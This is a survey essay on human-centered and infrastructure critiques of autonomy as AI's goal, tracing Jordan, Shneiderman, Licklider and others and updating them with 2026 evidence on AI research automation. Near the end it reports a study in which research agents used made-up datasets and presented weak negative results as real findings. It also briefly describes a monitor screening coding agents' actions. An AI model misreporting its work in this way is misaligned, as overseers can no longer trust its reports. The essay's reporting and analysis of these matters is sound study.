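# Human-centered and intelligent-infrastructure critiques of autonomy as the goal of AI, 2018–2022

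## Autonomy as a goal of AI research, and the alternatives in 2018

Between 2018 and 2022 several well-known computer scientists and economists argued that research in artificial intelligence (AI) had the wrong aim, which they saw as building machines that match people and work without them. Michael Jordan, who works on machine learning and statistics at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted engineers to attend to the large systems in which people, data and machines already depend on one another. Ben Shneiderman, a specialist in human–computer interaction at the University of Maryland, wanted designs that give users both more automation and more control. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argued that machines that stand in for people concentrate wealth and power, and the essay "How AI Fails Us" made the same argument.

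These critics agreed more on what they opposed than on what they proposed instead, and they did not always describe what they opposed the same way. Much of the dispute depends on what people mean by "agent", "autonomy" and "augmentation".

### Agents

The standard textbook notion of an agent is very broad. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines an agent as "an entity that perceives and acts", and his examples include people, robots, programs, companies and even thermostats. A thermostat perceives the temperature and acts on the boiler. On this view, designing an AI system means designing a mapping from a stream of perceptions to a stream of actions. David Poole and Alan Mackworth organise their textbook around the same idea, and its first chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, defines the field as "the study of computational agents that act intelligently".

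According to Russell, reasoning, planning and learning all serve action, which explains the emphasis on acting even though most people associate intelligence with thinking. He adds that an old theory of rational action gave the young field the test of intelligence it lacked. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld proposed choosing the act with the highest expected value, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, the value an outcome has to the person choosing. In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility. One axiom is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Some early AI researchers tried to emulate human thought, but rationality prevailed as the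 standard, so a machine is considered more intelligent the better it is at choosing actions likely to serve its objectives.

Russell calls the resulting approach the standard model: people supply the objective and the machine finds the actions. In route-finding, the programmer supplies a destination and a cost for each stretch of road, and the program searches for the cheapest path. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward *r* for each step and a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The program then learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

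The definition doesn't require a machine to resemble a person or to work without one, but it measures only the machine's performance. The person sets the objective at the start and has no further role. The field also had a goal that went well beyond this definition. Russell says that from the beginning its long-term goal was general-purpose AI, meaning systems that quickly learn to do well at any task people do well. He cites Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who predicted in 1957 that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Researchers thus still judged machines against human abilities after most had stopped using human thinking as the model.

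### Three meanings of autonomy

Poole and Mackworth use "autonomous" in its plain sense in *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of their textbook's 2023 edition. An autonomous agent acts in the world "without human intervention", while a semi-autonomous agent has a human in the loop who may supply perceptual information and carry out the task. In arguments about AI, people also use "autonomy" to mean that a system pursues its own goals, or that it does a job in place of a human worker.

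A delivery robot that carries parcels across a university campus is autonomous in the plain sense if nobody steers or watches it. It still has no goals of its own, because the customer chooses the address and the company writes the software. It also doesn't replace anyone if nobody delivered parcels on that campus before.

If an operator in another country drives the same robot by remote control and the university lets its courier go, the robot has replaced a worker without having any autonomy in the plain sense. Training might instead leave the robot with a tendency to seek out charging points whether or not it has parcels to deliver, while an operator must approve every move. The robot would then have something like a goal that nobody chose for it, even though it is constantly supervised.

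Russell fears losing control to machines, but he writes that the dangerous objectives would be ones people had put in themselves and specified badly. A machine can therefore act against its makers' wishes while pursuing exactly the objective they gave it. The phrase "goals of its own" can mislead here because it suggests that the machine develops desires spontaneously.

Critics of autonomy have often conflated these meanings. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) says that many AI researchers, developers and journalists hold a "traditional belief in computer autonomy", which he blames in part on the habit of ranking systems on one scale from human control to full automation. One of his own examples shows how the meanings differ. Lift passengers appreciate the high level of automation, he observes, yet think of themselves as operating the lift. It travels between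 floors without anyone's intervention but goes where the passenger wants.

### Augmentation before 2018

Automation means having a machine do a task that a person would otherwise do. Augmentation means extending what a person can do. The two often overlap. A pocket calculator automates long division, but it does nothing until someone presses the keys, and most people would say it augments the user. As research aims, they differ in whether researchers are trying to improve the performance of the machine alone or of a person using it.

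The second aim is nearly as old as AI. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. He had kept a record of his own working time in the spring and summer of 1957, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he once had to compare six experiments on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech. No two experimenters had measured noise in the same way, so he spent several hours making the figures comparable, and then a few seconds finding what he needed to know. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but it gave him reason to think that a machine could do most of the preparatory work in technical thinking and leave the rest to the person.

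Licklider distinguished his proposal from automation, which he described as "replacement of men". He wrote that the operators who remained in the large military and industrial systems of his day were there more to help than to be helped, and mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate. Those systems had "started out to be fully automatic but fell short of the goal". Critics were making almost the same complaints sixty years later.

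He did not think the partnership would last for ever, though. He conceded to "enthusiasts for artificial intelligence" that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone could do much military problem-solving by 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. He said that humans would set the goals "at least in the early years", but did not guarantee it after that. His case for augmentation rests on what machines cannot yet do, so it weakens as they improve, and a case meant to hold even for very capable machines needs another premise.

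Two years later Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, defined his aim in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", to understand it and to find solutions. He argued that the complexity of human problems was growing faster than population or output. In his example, an architect designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The architect tries out layouts on a hillside plot, specifies the walls and picks the fixtures. The clerk draws each view he asks for and calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. No human takes part in that last calculation, but the architect remains the designer throughout. Engelbart thus treated automated steps as an ordinary part of augmentation.

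Engelbart's more original claim, in the second part of *Augmenting Human Intellect*, was that a trained person and that person's tools, language and methods of work should be studied as a single system. He argued that a change in one part could spread through the rest. He imagined a writing machine that could copy passages from old drafts at the sweep of a stylus. The first gain would be faster typing, but writers who could rearrange text easily would soon compose differently, writing down ideas in any order and sorting them later. An engineer who tested only the machine would miss most of the benefit. Engelbart did not oppose AI, and in *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness* he named work in artificial intelligence and heuristic programming as perhaps the most useful guide for his early activities.

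Shneiderman and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory argued for the two traditions in debates at two user-interface conferences in 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), which contains excerpts from the debates, anticipates much of the later argument. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his name for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the effect within about a tenth of a second and can undo their actions. He showed a plot of 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days they had waited for a decision on their treatment. Odd lines of points that first looked like a bug in the program were groups whom police in one county had brought in on a single day on the same drugs charge. Shneiderman said it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate everything people can notice at a glance.

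Maes replied that people would have to delegate because the web was too large and changeable to display, most new users had no training, and they had more and more to keep track of. Her group's software agents learned a user's interests and acted while the user did other things. Maes answered the objection that agents leave people ignorant by saying that she did not want to learn to repair her car either. One of the agents sold second-hand goods. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, to go no lower than $9, and to hold out for most of two months before dropping the price. This program was autonomous in the plain sense, and its goal came entirely from the student.

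Maes and Shneiderman moved closer together than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary, insisted that users must be able to bypass an agent, and said she worked on tasks where errors do little harm. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", agreeing that adaptive algorithms could be useful out of the user's sight as long as the interface stayed predictable. Maes attributed much of their disagreement to the different problems they worked on, since he designed for professionals with well-organized data and she designed for untrained people using the web, where information was poorly organized. Neither presented experiments showing which approach worked better, and Shneiderman ended by asking for studies of real users doing real tasks.

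Shneiderman would not compromise on responsibility. He argued that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages people to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators have caused. Maes agreed that people should answer for their agents, but did not think the problem was specific to agents. Unlike Licklider's argument, Shneiderman's does not assume that machines are bad at anything, because even a flawless agent would leave open the question of who is responsible for its actions.

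Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research tried to combine the two approaches. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) set out twelve principles for interfaces in which either the user or the program can take the initiative, and illustrated them with LookOut, an assistant for arranging meetings. When the user opened an email, LookOut used a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked a question, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

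The choice between acting and waiting follows from expected utility. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the service. Let *B* be how much better it is to act than to wait if the user does want it, and *C* how much better it is to wait if the user does not. Acting has the higher expected utility when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which gives a threshold of

*p*\* = *C* / (*B* + *C*).

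If an unwanted interruption does three times as much harm as a welcome one does good, the program should act only when it is more than 75 per cent sure that the interruption is welcome. The designer can therefore adjust the degree of human control as the harm from mistakes changes. Horvitz also wanted users to be able to start or stop the service directly, because the program will sometimes guess wrong. The calculation depends on sensible values for *B* and *C*, which are easier to set for a calendar than for a hospital. Russell thinks the standard model is unsafe because people cannot state their objectives completely. He later based his own alternative on the machine's uncertainty about the objective.

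### Why the question became pressing in 2018

By 2018 the alternatives to autonomy were more than half a century old, and researchers in human–computer interaction knew them well, but the successes that caught the public's attention came from elsewhere. In 2017 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, defeated the world Go champion Ke Jie at a game with some 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. Deep learning, which trains networks of many layers on large amounts of data, had also greatly improved image recognition, speech recognition and translation. A match between a program and a champion is an unusually pure case of a machine working alone at something people do. It made a memorable picture of what AI was for, but not a representative one, because the rules of Go fix the objective and a bad move harms nobody outside the game.

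Meanwhile, the meaning of "AI" was changing. Journalists and companies had begun to apply the term to what researchers had for decades called machine learning, including routine uses such as approving loans, detecting card fraud and filtering spam. The term now covered both these statistical tools and the old project of building a machine with human abilities, so it became easy to judge the tools by the project's aims. Jordan objected to this in an essay of April 2018. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the Computing Community Consortium's blog, Wright (2018) reported Jordan's warning that the public discussion could blind people to "the full scope of AI, intelligence augmentation, and intelligent infrastructure".

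Some of the people who had built the new systems were also uneasy. In 2018 Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, called for a human-centered approach to AI. That October Stanford announced an institute for human-centered AI, which opened in March 2019 with Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy as its directors. Shneiderman cited Li and Jordan as evidence that leading AI researchers now saw the need for human-centered design. This did not mean they agreed on what was wrong with autonomy, and the main texts of the next four years differ considerably on that question.

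### The main texts

- **April 2018:** Jordan publishes "Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet" on the website Medium.
- **June 2019:** The *Harvard Data Science Review* publishes the journal version of Jordan's essay, with replies from other researchers.
- **February 2020:** Shneiderman circulates "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy", an extract from a book in preparation.
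- **December 2021:** Seven authors, among them Jordan and the economist Daron Acemoglu, publish "How AI Fails Us".
- **January 2022:** Shneiderman's book *Human-Centered AI* appears, and Brynjolfsson releases "The Turing Trap".

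## Michael Jordan's case for intelligent infrastructure

About fourteen years before he published "Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet", Michael Jordan went with his pregnant wife to an ultrasound. A geneticist pointed out white spots around the heart of the fetus. She said they were markers for Down syndrome and that the risk was now 1 in 20. The couple could find out for certain through amniocentesis, which tests the fetus's chromosomes using fluid drawn from around it, but the procedure had roughly a 1-in-300 chance of killing the fetus.

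Jordan looked into where these numbers came from and learned that a British study about ten years earlier had established the spots, which reflect calcium build-up, as a predictor of Down syndrome. He noticed that the clinic's machine had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the one in the study, and he told the geneticist that the spots were probably noise. She replied that this explained why the clinic's Down syndrome diagnoses had begun to rise a few years before, when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the amniocentesis, and Jordan's wife later gave birth to a healthy girl.

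A change of machine can greatly alter the risk a test implies, as an example with invented figures shows. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a condition after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the frequency of the sign in affected cases divided by its frequency in unaffected ones. Suppose the odds beforehand are 1 to 570, and the old machine shows spots in 30 per cent of affected fetuses and 1 per cent of the others. The ratio is 30, so the odds rise to 1 to 19, a risk of 1 in 20. If a sharper machine shows specks of noise in a further 9 per cent of each group, the ratio falls to 3.9 and the risk to about 1 in 147, but a geneticist who relies on the old study will still say 1 in 20.

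At a risk of 1 in 20, most such babies would be unaffected, so the girl's good health does not prove Jordan right. The rise in diagnoses after the new machine arrived is better evidence, though it comes from one remark about one clinic. Jordan was convinced by a rough calculation that many thousands of people worldwide had received the same diagnosis that day and that some babies had died needlessly, but he did not publish his figures.

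Jordan called the problem one of provenance, a term from database research. It covers where data came from, what people inferred from them, and whether those inferences apply to the case at hand. The geneticist had seen the spots correctly, and a program that read scans as well as she did would have repeated her mistake. The clinic had no routine way to check that a risk figure still held for the machine it was using.

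A trained person can do this for one patient. Jordan wanted a medical system that could do it on a planetary scale without such detailed human oversight, so he did not object to autonomy in the plain sense. Wright was more cautious, and wrote in the blog post about his essay that detailed human oversight of AI "is not something we can skip".

### Three aims

In the 2019 *Harvard Data Science Review* version of his essay, Jordan separates three ambitions that people often lump together as AI. He uses "human-imitative AI" for the 1950s aspiration to create, in software and hardware, an entity with human-level intelligence that should seem to be one of us mentally, if not physically. Intelligence augmentation (IA) uses computation and data to provide services that extend human intelligence and creativity. Intelligent infrastructure (II) is a web of computation, data and physical things that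 makes human surroundings more supportive, interesting and safe. Besides internet-connected devices, II needs systems that learn about the world from the data those devices produce.

Human-imitative AI is judged by the machine's performance, while intelligence augmentation (IA) is judged by the user's, which is roughly how automation differs from augmentation. Intelligent infrastructure (II) is judged by how well a whole arrangement of people, devices and institutions works.

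Jordan counts a search engine as intelligence augmentation (IA) because it extends the user's memory and factual knowledge. The user types a query, reads the results and decides what to believe. The company behind it also copies pages from millions of publishers, learns from users' clicks and auctions space to advertisers. Jordan assigns questions about incentives, such as whether publishers get enough readers in return to keep writing, to intelligent infrastructure (II).

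Jordan also gives translation as an example of intelligence augmentation (IA), because it helps people communicate. But researchers have long graded translation programs by comparing their output with human translations, so a better program is also progress in human-imitative AI. The same program that helps a traveller read a menu can replace a translator if a publisher uses it instead of hiring one.

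His main example of II is the medical network he imagined after the ultrasound. Data would flow between doctors and devices in and around patients' bodies. The system would combine blood tests, DNA and environmental data with population genetics and the scientific literature. It would track where its conclusions came from and how reliable they were, much as banks do for payments. It would help doctors make diagnoses, which is IA, and it might well contain a program that matches a radiologist at reading scans. Jordan's terms therefore classify research aims better than they classify machines, and he objected to the priority that one of those aims had received.

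### Jordan's argument

The case for changing that priority has four premises:

1. Success in human-imitative AI has been limited.
2. Success in human-imitative AI would not be sufficient to solve the important problems of IA and II.
3. It is not necessary for solving them either.
4. II has hard problems of its own that are not central to research on human-imitative AI.

Jordan concluded that people should work directly on intelligence augmentation and intelligent infrastructure, and create a new branch of engineering to do it. People built bridges before civil engineering existed, and some collapsed. He thought companies and governments were building systems for large-scale decisions in the same way, without settled design principles. Because so much of the data would come from people, he wanted the social sciences and humanities to help shape the new discipline.

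He supported the claim of limited success with history. The founders of AI had set out to capture high-level reasoning and thought, which he said remained elusive sixty years later. Most of what people now called AI had come from statistics, pattern recognition and control theory, so on his account even the successes owed little to the attempt to imitate people. Backpropagation, the method used to adjust neural networks to reduce their errors, first arose in control theory, and one of its early uses was to optimise the thrust of the Apollo spacecraft.

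Jordan used self-driving cars to argue that imitating human intelligence would not be sufficient. He expected a transport system built around such cars to look more like air-traffic control than like today's collection of inattentive drivers who see only what is in front of them. Even if every car drove as well as a careful person, each would still have to guess what the others would do, and together they could still jam a city at rush hour. Driverless taxis now share ordinary streets with human drivers, so the cars themselves could be deployed without such a system.

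Jordan's air-traffic control example is a good argument against pursuing machines that match people at a single skill, but a weaker one against pursuing a machine that matches people at everything, since people designed air-traffic control and such a machine presumably could too. Jordan knew of this objection. Some of his colleagues held that human-imitative AI includes intelligence augmentation and intelligent infrastructure, because a machine with human abilities would be the best hope of solving the problems in both.

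He replied that this had little historical precedent. Civil engineering did not develop through attempts to create an artificial bricklayer. He asked whether people who wanted to build chemical factories should first have created an artificial chemist and left it to work out how. He also doubted that human intelligence was the right model, because people reason badly about some things and did not evolve to make decisions on the scale that II requires. He thought a machine that imitated people, corrected their faults and coped with problems of any size belonged in science fiction.

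The history shows that an artificial chemist is unnecessary, but not whether creating one might be quicker. The detour saves time if creating the chemist and having it design the factory takes less time than people would need to design the factory themselves. In 2018 nobody could reliably estimate how long creating the chemist would take, which was a good reason not to rely on the detour. The necessity argument therefore depends partly on the claim of limited success, although Jordan presents them as separate points and calls necessity and sufficiency more important.

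Jordan says II faces several problems that human-imitative AI neglects. Knowledge in a large system is spread across many places, changes quickly and may be inconsistent, as when two hospitals hold different lists of one patient's allergies. Some decisions have to be made close to the patient or the vehicle because there is no time to consult a distant data centre. There is a great deal of data about some individuals and very little about most, so a treatment that works on average may not suit a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses. Organisations that hold useful data often compete or answer to different authorities. People also need a reason to take part, so designers have to think about incentives and prices as well as algorithms.

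Jordan still considered human-imitative AI a worthy goal. He complained that the fashion for training networks to mimic narrow skills was distracting from the classical problems of human-imitative AI. These included getting language systems to grasp meaning, representing cause and effect, handling uncertainty, and building systems that form and pursue long-term goals.

### How far imitation has come

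Jordan still held this view in 2021, when The Institute, a magazine of the engineers' association IEEE, quoted him as saying that "for the foreseeable future" computers would not match people at reasoning abstractly about real-world situations. Language models have since made the broader claim of limited success look dated.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays skilled professionals to do a task and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on over a hundred such tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the agent has a 50 per cent chance of success. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos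 Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's estimate of that model's horizon as "at least" 16 hours.

That November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities were also getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a news report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

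The results in mathematics may be even more striking. In *AI #196*, the commentator thezvi reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He adds that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If this single commentator's account is correct, high-level reasoning is no longer elusive in at least one of the fields where people prize it most.

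Jordan's history also needs revising, because imitation has contributed more than he expected. A language model first learns by imitation, predicting text that people have written. Much of its later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which its attempts are scored. This method has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

None of this shows that machines can do whatever a person can do in a week. METR says its horizon is closer to what a new employee or outside contractor could do than to what someone who knows the project could do. Its tasks are also "cleaner" than most paid work, and agents do much worse when people judge the result as a whole than when a program runs a set of checks. Agents' results vary even among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's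 GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Some of the November tests called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI handles far shorter tasks in those companies' everyday work than the benchmarks suggest. He adds that the length of the internal tasks OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. He still calls the capabilities impressive and does not deny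 the gains; his evidence concerns their size and speed.

Jordan's first premise therefore fails as he wrote it. A narrower version has support, because machines are still worse than people at open-ended work where success is hard to define or slow to appear. His phrase about reasoning abstractly "about real-world situations" is fairly close to that version.

### The artificial chemist

Jordan meant the artificial chemist as a joke about a strategy no sensible engineer would adopt, but AI companies have since adopted a very similar one. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It expects benefits including cheaper advanced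 intelligence, progress on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want), and help in securing critical infrastructure. OpenAI plans to create the researcher first and then have it help with the other problems.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was delegating a great deal of work to agents, using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Yet over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI also warned that the amount of code its teams write, though easy to count, is hard to interpret, because the steps that are hard to automate will come to limit the overall pace.

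Anthropic published its own measure in the same month. The company rates its research work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At AL4 the AI "leads", which is weaker than it sounds, because the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt but a person still supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, a steep rise from less than 1 per cent in February, but had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

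METR then examined Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks and reported in November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the share as around 80 per cent, which METR called very uncertain, and adds that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Readers therefore cannot test the figure, whereas Jordan could look up the study behind the geneticist's figure of 1 in 20.

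Most of that acceleration came from researchers who used AI as an assistant. This is intelligence augmentation by Jordan's definition, even though the company hopes to automate more of the work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace of development could increase further.

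The best test of whether AI can do research on its own is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model credit, further computing power for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up their findings, which were not yet public.

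The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions close to those of the human researchers, then tested their ideas on small datasets, some of them made up for the purpose, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

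Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results, so the failures were probably not peculiar to one model. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew a machine had written the work they graded and may have preferred their own approach. Companies have since released stronger models, but METR's November tests, in which newer models failed to design a useful evaluation, point to the same weakness in judgment.

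These findings are fairly consistent. AI can speed up research considerably if people choose the questions and notice when an approach has failed, but it does badly when it has to do both itself. The strategy Jordan ridiculed, building an AI to do the research, is now taken seriously, although nobody has yet shown that it works and it has hardly been tested on the problems he cared about. In 2026, AI research systems are used mainly to build better AI, and we can't infer from a doubling in the pace of that work how long it would take to build a reliable medical data network.

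### The argument without its first premise

If the claim of limited success proved completely wrong and machines came to match people at every mental task, part of Jordan's case would fail too. Every clinic could use a machine as good at statistics as Jordan to look up the British study and compare the scanners, as he did. Many parents would then get a better estimate of their risk without a redesign of the medical system. Jordan assumed that case-by-case checking could not be the answer because trained people are scarce, but machines with the same skills might not be.

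Such a machine would still depend on what others had recorded and were willing to share. Jordan could make his comparison because he could find out which kind of scanner the researchers had used. Only the clinic knew the most important clue, that diagnoses had jumped when the new machine arrived. If clinics had pooled their figures, someone might have noticed the jump early. Rival hospitals may refuse to pool data because they fear losing patients or being sued. A more intelligent machine could draft an agreement for them, but it could not make them sign it. The insufficiency premise is strongest for problems like this, where the obstacle is consent or conflicting interests.

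Anthropic's own operations give some support to the premise. Mint reports that roughly 30,000 agents were at work on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in the month. A second system flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases went to people. Although the agents were capable, the company had to build this infrastructure because it was running so many of them.

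The necessity argument is weaker. People can still build II without first creating an artificial engineer, but that no longer settles where they should put their effort. If *a* in the earlier comparison is a few years, building an artificial researcher first might be faster. At present, current systems' weak judgment counts against that route. Nobody can score the design of a medical network automatically, its faults may take years to appear, and hospitals and patients may disagree about what counts as success. Current systems do worst under these conditions. Like Licklider's case for symbiosis, this defence of Jordan could stop holding as machines improve.

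Jordan's complaint about neglect concerns what researchers choose to work on, so it does not depend on the limits of machines. AI progress in coding and mathematics might even make the neglect worse by drawing more effort towards problems with checkable answers. He thought the most important gap was the lack of economic ideas in the design of intelligent infrastructure. By 2021, according to The Institute, he was developing a research agenda in which market mechanisms give learning agents incentives to gather useful data and coordinate their decisions.

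## The replies to Jordan, and markets as a second model of intelligence

Jordan worked out the economic side of his argument while answering his colleagues. In 2019 the *Harvard Data Science Review* published eleven commentaries on his essay, along with his rejoinder, "Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics". Most commentators accepted his distinction between human-imitative AI and other aims, but Brendan McCord and Andrew Lo did not. Barbara Grosz praised the essay but thought it left out important parts of the story.

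### McCord, Lo and Grosz

McCord, who had worked on AI strategy for the US Department of Defense, asked what should guide researchers if not the brain. He found it "exceedingly difficult to imagine what other intelligence there could be". If he was right, Jordan was asking researchers to give up their only working example of intelligence. This objection went further than the defence of the artificial chemist, which was only that imitating people might be the best route to Jordan's goals.

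McCord also thought Jordan contradicted himself about whether a revolution was under way. Jordan replied that plentiful data, cheap computing and better methods of analysis were revolutionary forces, but that nobody had yet solved the problems they created. Stephen Hanson wrote a rebuttal saying that the revolution had arrived, and debated the question with Jordan in a conversation transcribed in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021).

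Lo, a financial economist at MIT, argued that people now live in surroundings very unlike those of the Ice Age, and that modern AI is too powerful to entrust to them as they are. He wanted researchers to model how people decide, including their lapses, and to design algorithms and interfaces that compensate for them. Jordan said this was intelligence augmentation under another name and suggested calling it "stupidity mitigation". He agreed that people see false positives everywhere in large datasets, but doubted that modelling this tendency was the best way to avoid it.

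In the ultrasound case, Lo's approach might mean studying how geneticists respond to risk figures and programming the scanner to warn them about old studies. Jordan would rather have the medical network correct the figure before anyone saw it. This would reach more patients, but parents would still have to weigh the corrected risk against the risk of amniocentesis. People misjudge accurate figures too, so Lo's research would be useful even if Jordan's network were built.

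Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard, wrote in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence"* (2019) that Jordan had missed a historical lesson and a crucial dimension of the engineering problem. She returned to the old split between AI and human–computer interaction. In *AI and HCI*, Grudin traces that split partly to different time scales. AI researchers pursued ambitious long-term aims on expensive machines, while specialists in human–computer interaction made quick improvements to hardware that many people already used. The two groups judged success differently and competed for resources.

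This history was awkward for Jordan's call for a new discipline built around people and machines, because Licklider, Engelbart and their successors had been working on part of it for decades. Jordan answered that he did not know which camp he belonged to, since neither had taken much interest in statistics or optimisation, which had produced most of the recent progress. He could also have pointed out that Engelbart's architect and Horvitz's calendar user each worked with one machine, whereas a medical network has to serve hospitals, patients and companies that want different things.

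### Recycled intelligence

In *Comments on Michael Jordan's Essay "The AI Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet"* (2019), the statistician David Donoho argued that programs match human scores on some tasks because people have recorded what they do and the programs reuse the records. He called this "recycled intelligence", a phrase Jordan took up, and denied that it augments anyone, since it adds nothing to the range of things people can do. He also warned that it could give systematically wrong answers. His example was the spellchecker, which is as likely to put memorable errors into a careful speller's text as to improve it. Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019) quotes the central passage of Donoho's comments.

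Jordan thought the phrase fitted supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, but not AlphaGo, which tried vast numbers of moves in a simulator and kept those that succeeded. He and the roboticist Rodney Brooks both doubted that recycling and trial and error would achieve what the founders of AI had wanted. Language models have since combined the two, and their progress suggests that Jordan underestimated the combination.

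Candès, Duchi and Sabatti (2019), whose commentary has the same title as Donoho's, supported Jordan for a different reason, arguing that a machine that imitates people inherits their limits. They also discussed fairness as equality of opportunity, a standard that matters once people start paying for priority.

### What the Martians would copy

Jordan answered McCord by imagining Martian computer scientists who study the Earth for ideas. They notice human brains but cannot work out how thought arises from each brain's roughly hundred billion neurons, each very complex. They also notice that almost every restaurant in a city has the ingredients for every dish on its menu, day after day, though nobody plans this for the whole city. A cook orders more onions when the sack is nearly empty, a wholesaler raises the price when stocks run low, and a farmer plants more the next year.

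Each of these people knows very little about the city's food. Jordan nevertheless called the whole system intelligent "by any reasonable definition", because it adapts to events, rarely breaks down, works at small and large scale and has lasted for thousands of years. He also thought its principles were less mysterious than the brain's. Many market decisions require little of the person making them, so engineers could reproduce them in software and concentrate on how they fit together. He wanted economics to join computer science and statistics as an equal partner, not to replace computer science.

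### The road to the airport

Jordan's main example is recommendation systems. An online bookshop finds customers who bought the same books and suggests to each what the others bought. Thousands of people can follow the same suggestion because the printer can make more copies. Roads and restaurants have limited space, so a suggestion that suits one person can be bad advice when too many people follow it.

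An example with invented figures shows how this happens. Suppose 100 drivers are going to the airport. Road A takes 20 + 0.5*x* minutes when *x* drivers use it, and road B always takes 50. An app that bases its advice on current traffic will recommend road A when it is empty. The trip takes 25 minutes if ten drivers follow the advice, but 70 if all 100 do.

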